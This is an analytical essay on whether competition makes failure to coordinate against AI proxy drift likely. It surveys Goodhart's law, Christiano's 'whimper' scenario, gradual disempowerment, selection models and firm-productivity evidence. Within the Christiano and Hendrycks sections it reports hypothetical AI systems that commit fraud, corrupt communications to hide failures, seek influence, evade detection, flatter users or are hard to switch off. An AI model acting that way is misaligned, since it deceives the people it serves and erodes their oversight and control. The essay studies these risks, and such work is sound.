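# Whether competition makes a failure to coordinate on AI proxy drift the expected outcome

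## The argument from competition to a failure to coordinate

Organisations guide their decisions by proxies, which are measurable targets that stand in for something harder to measure. A company tracks its profit, a police force the number of reported crimes, and a school its test results. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are good at improving results on such targets, and software already makes some of the decisions that people used to make in trading, logistics and product recommendation. Delegation means letting an AI system make, or in effect settle, decisions that people made before.

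Proxy drift is a growing gap between a proxy and what people wanted from it, and it may occur as AI systems optimise proxies harder and over more decisions. Hardly anyone wants it, but several writers on AI risk expect it because they think a firm, army or state that holds back from delegating decisions to AI will lose to rivals that don't hold back. If they are right, the world is heading for a coordination failure, an outcome that all or most parties like less than one they could have reached by acting together. Critics doubt that delegation gives such an advantage, that rivals are so bad at keeping agreements, or that the harm would stay hidden for so long.

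### Goodhart's law

A school district wants children to learn, but learning is hard to see, so it measures test scores. The scores are a fair guide until the district ties school budgets to them and teachers move hours from history and music into test practice. Scores then rise, but the children learn no more than before, and perhaps less. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now know the law in a looser form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

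*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the mechanisms behind the law into four types, which the school example can illustrate. In the regressional type, a class at the top of the table is probably both well taught and lucky, so its real learning lags behind its score. This affects every imperfect measure. In the extremal type, a link between scores and learning that held among ordinary schools may break at scores that no ordinary school ever reached. In the causal type, drilling exam technique raises scores without improving learning. In the adversarial type, a teacher whose pay depends on the results may alter the answer sheets. Manheim and Garrabrant think the importance of these effects depends on how much optimisation power goes into the proxy, which makes them especially serious for AI.

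Using a proxy does not always end badly, though. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth works out when it does, using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In this model, true value depends on *n* features of the world, the proxy depends on only some of them, and resources are limited. Maximizing the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level, because any resource still spent on those features could raise the proxy instead.

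Neth's numerical example fits the school well enough. Let *x* be the learning that tests capture and *y* the rest of an education, let true value be *x* + *y*, and let the budget require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* stay at or below 20, with neither quantity below zero. The best the school can do is about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. A school that maximises *x* alone ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero. Whether that is a loss depends on where the school started. From 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25, but from 2 of each it rises slightly, from 4. Neth's condition for harm is that some neglected feature is above its minimum today, and that every state in which it falls to the minimum is worse than today's. That seems a modest assumption about a tolerable society. But the result describes only where the process ends, not how fast it gets there, which matters for whether people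 notice in time.

### Christiano's "whimper"

*What failure looks like* (2019) is the best-known account of proxy drift across a whole society. Its author, Paul Christiano, is a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want). He starts by contrasting two tasks. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work, or build a model of Bob and search it for whatever will sway him. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick signal shows that he has got it right, so someone has to understand the question. The same difference separates reducing reported crime from preventing crime, and improving people's reported satisfaction with life from helping them live well.

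Machine learning widens the gap because it is a way to search through an enormous number of strategies and actions. It speeds up the pursuit of goals whose progress can be scored. Human deliberation about what kind of future to want gets no comparable boost, and Christiano argues that over time it loses ground to forms of reasoning improved by trial and error.

People then harness the new power by writing proxies for what they care about, and the proxies come apart. Christiano gives four cases.

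- Corporations deliver value to consumers as measured by profit. In the end this mostly means manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
- Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world. Advisers surround them and manipulate them into believing that they have had an effect.
- Law enforcement drives down complaints and raises the reported sense of security, eventually by hiding its own failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens.
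- Legislation comes to look as if it addresses real problems, while it undermines people's ability to perceive problems at all.

The policing case has a small precedent that doesn't involve AI. American police departments use CompStat to track crime and police activity, and the figures affect officers' pay and promotion. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), Sam Clarke reports that New York's recorded crime was down 80 per cent in one year, while officers put the real fall at about 40 per cent. His source is a podcast, so the figures may be unreliable, but under-reporting is what we would expect from Goodhart's law.

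In Christiano's account, this happens gradually. For a while, people recognise the problems, improve the proxies and add ad hoc restrictions against manipulation. His later story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), gives examples from this period. An AI financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme; a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist; in a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so that everything looks fine. Each time, people fix the measure, for instance by penalising fraud that comes to light later, auditing the auditors, or adding satellites and cameras. The fixes work, but they accumulate into a system that no person understands.

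By that point in the 2019 essay, repairing the proxies has become too hard for unaided human reasoning. It requires trial and error, which requires another measurable target. Large attempts at reform run into "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for a while, educated people disagree in good faith, and popular reform movements are strong but badly aimed. Some states slow down, but they "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". Their example doesn't persuade others, because looking prosperous is one of the things the system optimises. Humans gradually lose control, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper".

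Part II of the essay is about influence-seeking AI systems, which act to gain or keep power and behave well only as long as good behaviour helps them do so. It ends with a sudden chain of automation failures from which people cannot recover. Part I's scenario does not require any AI system to pursue anything beyond the proxy its owners gave it.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the fears in the essay do not fit the large literature on agency failures, the cases in which someone pays an agent whose knowledge and actions they cannot fully observe. In these cases the employer usually gets less of what they wanted, and sometimes pays the agent a premium. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) examines how far such models can test the plausibility of AI scenarios. Hanson's objection is a fair challenge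 to the idea that badly supervised agents must lead to disaster. It bears less directly on competition, because an employer who is losing out can normally sack the agent, whereas Christiano's braking states would lose to a neighbour if they did so.

The argument depends heavily on that sentence about braking states, which the 2019 essay does not defend. The 2021 story gives more detail. People there can still shut the automated economy down, but no country can do so alone "without resigning yourself to military irrelevance", and its own AI systems produce good forecasts of what would happen if it stopped and China did not. Christiano describes a world in which alignment is harder than he expects, society is more competent and the outcome is worse, perhaps at the 10th to 20th percentile on each count, and he does not present it as his central forecast.

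### The premises

Clarke noticed that Part I doesn't explain why people would not stop the trend before it was too late. He proposed five mechanisms to explain this, listing competition first. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader version, in which AI displaces people from the economy, culture and the state without any coordinated grab for power by the AI systems. Together, these works support an argument with four premises.

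1. Delegation brings a competitive advantage.
2. The advantage is large enough to displace cautious rivals or convert them.
3. Rivals cannot hold a joint limit on delegation.
4. People do not recognise the harm before lock-in, the point after which they can no longer reverse delegation at a price they would pay.

Therefore a failure to coordinate is the outcome to expect.

All four depend on the assumption that proxies drift when AI systems optimize for them hard. Without drift, delegation would change the method but do little harm.

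Premise 1 amounts to the claim that the cost of caution is positive. The cost of caution is what an organisation loses against its rivals by delegating less, minus the losses that caution spares it. It can be negative, as it was for the client whose AI adviser bought into a Ponzi scheme and who would have done better with a slower human adviser. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to be clearly positive once systems are capable enough. They argue that AI can work without fatigue, copy itself for the price of computing power and decide faster than people, so firms that keep strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". This is a prediction about future systems, and a positive cost of caution today would not establish it.

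Premise 2 concerns the size of the cost because a positive cost alone is not enough for the argument. Many firms survive for decades while doing something less profitably than they could, because they have enough slack to spend on aims other than winning without losing their place. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not", but the argument depends heavily on how long "eventually" is. If oversight costs a firm one per cent of its revenue, displacement may take so long that laws, owners and technology all change first. The premise also allows for conversion, in which the cautious firm survives but its board copies the rival's methods. This requires no bankruptcies and could happen much faster.

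The argument for premise 3 has the most familiar form. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes a choice between restraint and advance in which each actor does better by advancing, whatever the others do, but each advance makes everyone less safe. If the payoffs are like that, the conclusion follows. The paper derives them from first-mover advantages so large that falling behind may mean permanent displacement, so its premise 3 depends on a strong form of premise 2. Kulveit and colleagues add a reason why government may not solve the problem. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence public opinion and the state, which would have to limit them. Christiano calls his 2021 story similar in many ways to one by Andrew Critch, who makes much the same point about firms with his "production web" of automated companies. Christiano's story does contain treaties,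 and they hold as far as anyone can tell, but they deal with harms that people can see.

Competition does not by itself rule out cooperation. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), though pessimistic, accepts that selection sometimes favours cooperative strategies, but argues that AI deployment violates the conditions under which it does. If that is correct, premise 3 is a claim about those conditions, which someone could in principle change.

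Premise 4 matters only if rivals could hold a limit when they all saw the danger but cannot when they dispute it. If they could not hold a limit even with the harm in plain view, the premise would add nothing. Clarke observes that disagreement about how bad a collective problem is hinders collective action on it. So evidence that a harm will be visible weakens the argument only as far as visibility helps people to agree.

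Four premises that each look likely can still leave the conclusion less likely than not. If, for illustration, each premise has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, all four hold with a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Including uncertainty about the assumption of drift would lower the figure further. An advocate needs either near-certainty about most of the premises or a reason to think that coordination could also fail in other ways.

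### What "unable to coordinate" can mean

Each government in Christiano's 2021 story can stop its own factories, but none can bear the consequences of stopping alone. People who say that humanity would be "unable" to coordinate may mean any of three things.

On the *inevitable* reading, no choice open to anyone would avoid the failure. This reading is very hard to defend, because one workable route to a lasting limit would refute it.

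On the *robust* reading, coordination is likely to fail whoever the leaders are and whatever order events happen in. If the main AI companies had different heads, or the first big scandal came three years earlier, coordination would still usually fail. A few successes at coordination in other fields do not refute this reading, but its defenders must show what those successes depended on and that AI lacks it.

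On the *contingent* reading, failure would result from particular choices, such as a president declining to sign a treaty or a company releasing a product too soon. Other people in the same posts could have prevented it by choosing differently.

The robust reading best fits the writers above. Kulveit and colleagues write some sentences that make the failure sound inevitable, but when they ask whether people would notice and coordinate, they answer "Not necessarily", and they go on to propose countermeasures. Specialists' opinions seem to vary. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant expects market forces to push firms into releasing models even when the firms think outsized harm is probable. Another comment is that many actors have an interest in avoiding the danger and that this takes only "a little bit of coordination".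 These are single remarks, so they don't show how many experts would agree with either.

A common reply to Part I is that if no AI system is seeking power, proxy drift is "only" a human coordination failure, like overfishing or traffic jams, and people remain in charge. This is reassuring only if people could have coordinated, so how much it reassures depends on the reading. Under the robust reading, calling the failure human identifies its cause but gives almost no information about how likely it is. The reply does reassure under the contingent reading, because someone still has the power to choose differently.

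It also affects where effort should go. Christiano treats the scenario as what happens if intent alignment fails, so a technical method for giving AI systems hard-to-measure goals would remove much of the drift and leave rivals free to compete. Kulveit and colleagues instead think society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does its own job faithfully, and Clarke shares the worry. If they are right, some form of coordination is needed whatever engineers achieve. On the contingent reading, that means persuading the handful of people about to make the decisive choices, but on the robust reading, persuading them would change little unless caution also became less of a competitive disadvantage or a joint limit became easier to enforce.

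## How selection works on organisations

Whether an industry ends up delegating more depends on what happens to its cautious firms. They may shrink, their boards may copy a rival, or their managers may delegate more because they expect to fall behind.

Competitive selection occurs when organisations with a certain practice grow, survive or attract imitators more than those without it. This requires that organisations vary in the practice, that the differences correlate with success, and that the practice carries over from one period to the next (transmission), either because firms keep their habits or because other firms adopt them. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out much the same conditions for living things in 1970.

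Firms meet these conditions easily, so the claim that selection acts on them is nearly trivial, and the useful question is how fast it acts.

### The Price equation

George Price, who worked on the mathematics of evolution, gave his name to an equation that splits any change in an average into two parts. For delegation in a market over one year, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

- z is the share of its decisions that a firm delegates to AI, and z̄ is the average of z across the market, counting each firm in proportion to its size.
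- Δz̄ is the change in that average over the year.
- w is a firm's size at the end of the year divided by its size at the start. It is 1.05 for a firm that grew by 5 per cent and 0 for one that went bankrupt. The average of w is w̄.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of growth and delegation, which is the average of (w − w̄)(z − z̄). It is positive when the firms that delegate more than average also grow more than average.
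- Δz is the change in a firm's own delegation during the year, and E(w Δz) is the average of that change multiplied by w.

The first term is selection between firms. It can raise average delegation even if no firm changes what it does, because firms that delegate heavily gain market share. The second term is change within firms. Biologists mostly use it to correct for imperfect inheritance, but firms can change their practices while they exist, so here the second term may well be larger.

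The equation is true of every population by definition, so it can't be evidence that selection is strong anywhere. It does show that selection depends only on relative success. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the example of a gene that saves its whole species from extinction. The gene becomes no more common, because every member of the species benefits equally. A firm whose caution spares its entire industry a scandal is in the same position, because it pays for the caution and its rivals gain as much as it does.

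### A worked example

In this illustrative example, half of a market consists of cautious firms that delegate 20 per cent of their decisions and grow by 5 per cent a year. Firms in the other half delegate 80 per cent and grow by 8 per cent. Average delegation is therefore 50 per cent and average growth is 6.5 per cent. The real advantage from delegation could be much larger, much smaller or negative.

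Each group is 0.3 away from the average in delegation and 0.015 away in growth, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.015 = 0.0045. Dividing by w̄ = 1.065 gives about 0.0042. Selection between firms therefore raises average delegation by about 0.42 percentage points in the first year.

If the heavy delegators grow by 8 per cent a year and the cautious group by 5 per cent, and each starts with half the market, the heavy delegators will have 90 per cent of it after about 78 years. By then they will be nine times as large as the cautious group, since the ratio between the groups grows by a factor of 1.08/1.05 each year. This would take about 24 years with a growth gap of ten percentage points, and about 460 with a gap of half a point. If the heavy delegators started with 1 per cent of the market, the three-point gap would need about 240 years.

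Now suppose that each year a fifth of the remaining cautious firms copy the heavy delegators. In the first year this adds about 5.9 percentage points to average delegation, fourteen times as much as selection between firms adds. All of this increase comes through the second term of the equation. The heavy delegators reach 90 per cent in about seven years. The growth gap makes little difference to this, since without it they would still take just over seven years if firms kept copying at the same rate.

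### Elimination, imitation and anticipation

The example separates two routes to more delegation, and there is a third that needs neither bankruptcies nor anyone to copy.

In elimination, cautious firms lose market share or close. This happens only if delegating to AI gives their competitors a real advantage that lasts as long as the process takes. If delegation turned out to lose money, elimination would remove the heavy delegators instead.

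When selection works through imitation, cautious firms survive by giving up their caution and copying their rivals. Imitation can be fast, but it depends on what managers can see of their rivals and how they explain a rival's success. Managers can misread the reasons for that success and copy something unprofitable.

Anticipation leads managers to delegate before any rival has pulled ahead, because they fear elimination. Two firms that each delegate 20 per cent may both move to 80 if each believes the other is about to, even with no variation between them and no difference in growth. Low bankruptcy rates therefore don't rule out this route, although measured survival and productivity gaps are good evidence of how strong elimination is. States rarely disappear, so an argument about states has to rely mostly on the second and third routes.

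Whether selection works through elimination or anticipation matters for the rest of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that resisters will eventually be displaced seems to describe elimination, but the first few years would look the same if boards were only following each other. A cautious firm facing elimination needs relief from an actual loss, while one acting in anticipation may need only a credible assurance that rivals will also hold back.

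### Selection without foresight

Elimination can work on people who don't know it is happening. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows where the petrol is can predict which road will still have traffic. If the stations move to another road, the remaining traffic will be on that road instead, even though no traveller has changed route.

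In Alchian's more practical example, wages rise and every businessman surveyed says he has not adjusted his workforce. The firms that already used less labour now have a cost advantage and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm still ends up using less labour. Similarly, average delegation could rise even if every chief executive truthfully denied that competition had influenced a decision to delegate.

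This supports the argument from competition, but two other parts of the paper weaken it. The first is that firms need to make a profit to survive, but not the largest possible one. Alchian compares this to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if all the competitors loaf. A cautious firm that makes money can stay in business, and if a whole industry is cautious, no firm suffers for it until one of them becomes less cautious.

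Luck also affects which firms succeed. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long record of success is therefore weak evidence of good methods unless we know how many firms started out. But Alchian expects managers who can't work out the best action to copy whatever successful firms have in common. If the first firms to delegate heavily to AI happen to be rich technology companies, other firms may attribute their wealth to the delegation.

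In 1953 Milton Friedman claimed that selection leads firms to behave as if they maximised profit. Sidney Winter tested this claim in his doctoral thesis with simple formal models of an industry, and found that it depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned, as he recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016). So even in general, competition doesn't guarantee that only the most profitable practice survives unless certain conditions hold, and those conditions have to be checked.

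Winter and Richard Nelson later wrote *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the founding work of modern evolutionary economics. Their firms follow routines, which are established ways of setting prices, choosing inputs and so on, instead of calculating the best action each time. In their most elaborate model, profitable firms expand, while unprofitable ones shrink and look for better techniques. In *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics* (2002), Nelson and Winter still held that routines and skills govern what firms do, and that learning and selection together shape the routines.

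When a firm hands a decision to an AI system, it replaces one routine with another. The theory suggests that firms search for new methods mainly when they are doing badly, so a cautious firm with decent profits may feel no need to copy anyone. A yearly copying rate of one in five would then be too high for a prosperous market and perhaps too low for one in crisis. The theory also suggests that an AI system told to set prices for maximum profit would bring the proxy directly into day-to-day choices, where habit used to weaken its effect. Winter observes that the profit motive is probably strongest among top managers, while the people who make those choices follow standard procedures.

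### Braganza's model of competition on a proxy

When firms or people compete on a proxy, selection favours whatever raises the proxy. Oliver Braganza, in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018), built an agent-based model (a simulation of many separate decision-makers) to find out how far this goes. The agents could represent scientists competing on publication counts or hospitals competing on patient numbers. Braganza uses "corruption" to mean that work shifts from the real goal to the measure, whether or not anyone breaks a rule.

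The model usually has 100 agents, each with a talent *t*, an effort level *e* and a practice, which is represented by an angle θ. This angle is zero for an agent that works only for the proxy. The real goal lies at another angle, *g*. An agent's proxy score is *e* cos θ, and its contribution to the goal is *e* cos(*g* − θ). If *g* is 45 degrees, the proxy is fairly good, and even an agent that works only for the proxy contributes about 0.71 to the goal for each unit of effort. At 90 degrees such an agent contributes nothing, and beyond 90 degrees it harms the goal.

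Each round has two phases. In the first, the agents adjust their effort. They get satisfaction from contributing to the goal, in proportion to a constant *s*, and they want their proxy score to be above the survival threshold. Falling short of the threshold hurts 2.25 times as much as exceeding it by the same amount pleases. Effort *e* reduces an agent's utility by *e*²/*t*. In the second phase, each agent below the threshold is removed with some probability. A newcomer replaces each removed agent and inherits the practice of a randomly chosen winner, with a small random change. The model thus includes both elimination and a form of anticipation, since agents work harder for fear of removal.

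In the short run, the contest does some good. More talented agents tend to get higher scores, and the threat of losing makes many of them work harder. But some talented agents fall below the threshold even though they contribute more to the goal than the winners. When only the top tenth is safe, agents who are inclined to pursue the goal often find the threshold out of reach and give up.

Over longer runs, practices settle at a stable level of corruption. That level depends on how much information the proxy carries about the goal and how strongly the agents care about the goal for its own sake. Fiercer competition and a higher chance of removal mainly make the population reach that level sooner. The word "inevitable" in the title therefore means only that some corruption always appears; it need not take over completely.

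A simplified version of the equations shows why practice stops drifting before it reaches the proxy. In this version there is no contest, and the agent is motivated only by the goal. Its best effort is ½*ts* cos(*g* − θ), which falls as its practice moves away from the goal. Multiplying this effort by cos θ gives the agent's proxy score, which is highest when θ is half of *g*. If practice moves closer to the proxy than that, the work becomes so unrewarding that the agent's effort falls enough to lower its score. Adding back the reward for winning moves the most competitive practice closer to the proxy, but it still falls short as long as *s* is above zero.

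In the model, only people's desire to do their jobs well limits corruption. That is troubling for delegation, because if a nurse or a loan officer hands decisions to a system that pursues only the proxy, *s* is zero for those decisions and nothing limits corruption. Braganza did not model that case, and developers might be able to give AI systems some equivalent of *s*. The model also keeps the proxy fixed, whereas regulators and managers can replace a measure once they see people gaming it.

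### Hendrycks and natural selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies the theory to a different population, AI systems. The firms and armies that use them are the environment that determines which systems spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary because different users want different things. They resemble earlier systems because developers reuse code, data and designs, so transmission doesn't require biological reproduction. And some are more widely adopted than others.

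Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfishness, which he defines as behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. It requires no conscious motive. An AI system told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so the second will generally outperform the first. A system that is awkward to switch off is also more likely to remain in use. The definition is very broad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies it to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, because this reduces human control.

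Hard-to-remove systems can increase delegation without any firm losing to another, because each firm keeps the systems that are difficult to replace. This could also happen fast, since selection depends on the number of generations, and many generations of AI systems may pass in the time a firm takes to gain a few points of market share. The 78-year figure therefore can't be used to estimate how quickly AI systems themselves could change.

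Hendrycks's shorter account of firms describes both elimination and imitation. He writes that companies and countries that resist will "simply be outcompeted", and that companies with less capable designs will copy better ones. His best-developed commercial example is of imitation. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Microsoft is still one of the largest companies in the world.

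Hendrycks argues that the conditions for selection hold and concludes that only the intensity of the pressure remains in question. He expects it to be high if AI systems adapt rapidly, if there are many varied systems, or if economic and international competition is fierce. This is plausible, but in the Price equation the intensity determines how far selection moves an average, and the conditions can hold even when it moves by only a hundredth of a percentage point a year.

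The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar complaint in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that biology and economics are full of evolutionary models, and asked why Hendrycks had reached such an extreme conclusion without one. This objection applies equally to elimination and imitation, because without a model or data, nobody can say whether either would take five years or five hundred.

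Cowen also proposed two factors to include in a model. One is that people will initially reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and most people do not look for ruthless assistants. The other is that people can govern AI systems with contracts and incentives, as they do human agents, and would stop investing in systems that shirked completely.

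The point about pleasing users is a good reply to the claim that selection favours selfish systems, but a much weaker reply to the claim that competition increases delegation. People will probably hand more decisions to a system they like, so user choice could speed up imitation. It would reduce the harm only if what pleases users is also good for them and for everyone else affected. User satisfaction is itself a proxy, and Hendrycks had already noted that a system can spread by merely appearing useful, for instance by telling people what they want to hear. A firm may also be pleased with a pricing system whose costs fall on its customers.

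Hendrycks also doubts that deliberate human selection can easily cancel natural selection. A developer who removes selfish traits may end up with a less competitive system while others go on building selfish ones. How often this happens depends on how much caution reduces competitiveness. If businesses lose money on deceptive systems, the careful developer gains customers, and human and natural selection favour the same systems.

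### Poor transmission between firms

In a 2007 post that predates this debate, Yudkowsky objects to a different part of the comparison between companies and organisms. Corporations compete, sometimes spin off new companies and sometimes fail. But much of a corporation's character comes from its senior people, who can't be copied, so a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation, so a gene with a 3 per cent advantage can stay intact for the 768 generations it needs to spread.

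Yudkowsky accepts that incompetent firms go bust, which makes the surviving firms more competent on average. He compares this with stars. Those that burn out early are missing from the night sky, but later stars do not inherit the survivors' long lives. A single round of selection leaves a somewhat better set of firms, but complex adaptations take many rounds, each preserving the gains of the last.

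In the worked example, poor transmission can greatly weaken elimination. If 5 per cent of the firms on each side switch to the other practice every year for reasons unconnected with profit, perhaps because a new chief executive has different tastes, the heavy delegators' share of the market stops growing at about 56 per cent and never reaches 90 per cent. If only 1 per cent switch each year, it stops at about 75 per cent. Random switching has much less effect in the version with copying, where the heavy delegators still end up with about 84 per cent of the market when 5 per cent of firms switch each year.

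One reader replied to Yudkowsky that companies can copy a successful idea without anything like biological reproduction. Another pointed out that a single step of selection can have dramatic results if the dangerous variant already exists. Both replies apply to delegation, because human engineers design the complicated part, the AI system, and competition only has to favour one existing practice over another. In information theory terms, a practice needs less than one bit of selection to spread from half the market to 90 per cent. Yudkowsky accepts that bankruptcy supplies a few bits.

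Organisations also copy each other imperfectly. A third reader doubted that business concepts pass accurately from one mind to another, and a fourth claimed that few American companies ever adopted the statistical quality control that W. Edwards Deming and others promoted from the 1930s onwards. If that is right, useful methods can be publicly known for decades without spreading. AI may be easier to copy than a management philosophy, because firms can license the same software. But the licence doesn't give them the same staff or the same judgement about which decisions to hand over, so an imitator may buy the software without gaining whatever made it profitable for the first firm.

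Shared software also reduces the variation that selection works on. Once every firm delegates the same decisions to the same system, delegating gives no firm an advantage over the others, and the covariance falls to zero. That stops selection between firms but doesn't reverse the delegation.

None of this applies to anticipation. A manager who fears losing to a rival can act on that fear whether or not the rival's practice is heritable, easy to copy or even profitable. Evidence that cautious firms do well could change the manager's mind, as could a reason to believe that the rival will hold back too.

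## How strongly firms and states have been selected

If competition removed inferior practices quickly, firms making the same product would perform about equally well, because the worst would have closed or caught up. Economists can check this against government records on individual factories, and political scientists have counted the states that disappeared.

### Productivity gaps within industries

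Total factor productivity is the amount a producer makes from a given combination of labour, equipment and materials. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the average ratio is more than five.

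Syverson also notes that more productive businesses are more likely to survive, and that researchers find this in almost every country, period and industry. So selection acts on firms, but it leaves many weak producers in business at any one time.

Economists call these gaps persistent, though an individual plant's lead fades fairly fast. In the studies Syverson cites, a plant typically keeps 60 to 80 per cent of its lead or deficit from one year to the next. At 70 per cent, half of a lead is gone after about two years. Leads probably fade more slowly than this, because errors in a single year's figures make the fading look faster than it is. Even so, many leads may not last long enough for selection between firms to change an industry much.

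Newer figures show no sign that the gaps are closing. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024) covers 86 manufacturing industries. In the average industry, the plant at the 75th percentile was about 1.6 times as productive as the plant at the 25th in 1987, and about 1.7 times as productive in 2021. For output per hour worked, the ratio rose from about 2.3 to 2.6.

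The productivity gap between plants has widened mostly at the top. *Dispersion in Dispersion* (Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, 2022) found that between 1997 and 2016 the gap between the 99th and 90th percentiles grew about four times as much, in logarithms, as the gap between the 75th and 25th. The gap between the 10th and 1st percentiles had no upward trend, and the least productive plants stayed in business. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2018) found that since 2000 a US firm's productivity has had less influence on how fast it adds jobs, which suggests that selection between firms has weakened.

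Some of the measured productivity gap between firms reflects the quality of their workers rather than how the firms are organised. In *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, Fox and Smeets (2011) studied eight Danish industries and adjusted for worker quality using schooling, experience and pay. The ratio of productivity at the 90th percentile to that at the 10th fell from 3.27 to 2.68, which is still large.

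Even in an industry where firms this unequal survive, caution that raises a firm's costs by a few per cent can matter. A firm with revenue of $100 million and costs of $95 million would lose almost all of its profit if its costs rose by 5 per cent. Inefficient firms survive because something else makes up for the inefficiency, such as low wages, a loyal local market or an owner who accepts poor returns. A cautious firm needs some slack of this kind, and we can't tell from productivity figures alone how many firms have it.

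### Selection on profit

Most records contain a plant's revenue but not the quantity it makes, so a plant that charges high prices can look efficient. In a 2008 article, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson avoided this problem by studying eleven products that differ little from one American plant to another, including ready-mixed concrete, sugar and white bread. Census records gave physical quantities for these products between 1977 and 1997, which let the researchers separate a plant's efficiency from its prices and the demand for its goods.

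Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson found that selection acts on profitability, and that efficiency is only one part of it. Syverson describes differences in demand as extremely important in explaining which plants survived, even among plants making nearly uniform products. Efficient plants also tended to charge less, so ordinary revenue data understate their advantage.

A bank that keeps human loan officers instead of delegating their work to AI could survive with higher costs if enough customers prefer to deal with people. But a landlord whose pricing software finds tenants who will put up with a higher rent becomes more profitable without providing better housing. Competition would favour that landlord as readily as one who had found a cheaper way to repair roofs. Stronger selection on profit can therefore make proxy drift worse.

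### Badly managed firms and stronger competition

Management is a closer comparison with delegation than productivity is, because it concerns how a firm makes decisions. *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) surveyed 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Interviewers scored practices such as monitoring production, setting targets and rewarding staff, without telling the managers they were being scored. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive, yet every country had a long tail of extremely badly managed firms.

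Bloom and Van Reenen calculate that weak competition and family ownership, especially where control passes to the eldest son, together account for about half of this tail of badly managed firms. Both give a firm slack, although here the slack protects bad management.

These are correlations, but an experiment supports the same conclusion. A brief from the research programme PEDL (2017) describes a randomised trial in which manufacturing firms received consulting that cost about $250,000 per firm. A typical firm's profits rose by $325,000 in the first year. The consulting would have paid for itself in about nine months, but these firms had stayed in business without it.

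*Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2015) uses data on more than 10,000 firms in 30 countries to estimate how much of this selection comes from well-managed firms gaining market share. It attributes about a fifth of the differences in management between countries to this process. This process works better in some countries than others, so the speed of selection depends partly on institutions.

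Syverson's review has three cases that show what happens when competition is stronger, and two of them look like elimination. Concrete is expensive to transport, so its makers mostly compete with others nearby. In markets with more makers, customers can switch easily, and the least productive plants are missing. In American retail, productivity grew almost entirely because less efficient single-store firms closed and branches of national chains replaced them.

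The third is iron ore. American mines had produced about two tons per worker-hour for decades. Around 1980, Brazilian ore became as cheap as theirs in the Great Lakes region. The mines negotiated looser work rules, which let managers move workers between tasks and cut unneeded staff. By 1985 they were producing four tons per worker-hour. Almost all the gain came from existing mines changing their methods.

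The iron ore case is the best evidence here for the argument from competition. The industry kept the same practices for decades, then changed them within five years because its firms faced a visible rival whose prices they had to match. If AI gave one firm a similar advantage, its competitors' boards might drop their caution long before their firms went bankrupt.

Fear can also lead firms to adopt technology that is bad for them on average. Syverson points out that limited liability caps what owners can lose, so a firm close to bankruptcy has a reason to gamble on a risky new technology. Such a firm might delegate to an untested AI system even if it expected the system to usually lose money.

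But wide productivity gaps are evidence against fast imitation as well as fast elimination. If laggards could easily copy leaders, the gaps would be much smaller. Syverson concludes that something prevents less efficient producers from fully copying best practices, even though firms get a good deal of free information from competitors. In one study he reviews, plants caught up faster with the leader in their own country than with the world leader, and those far enough behind the world leader were not catching up with it at all.

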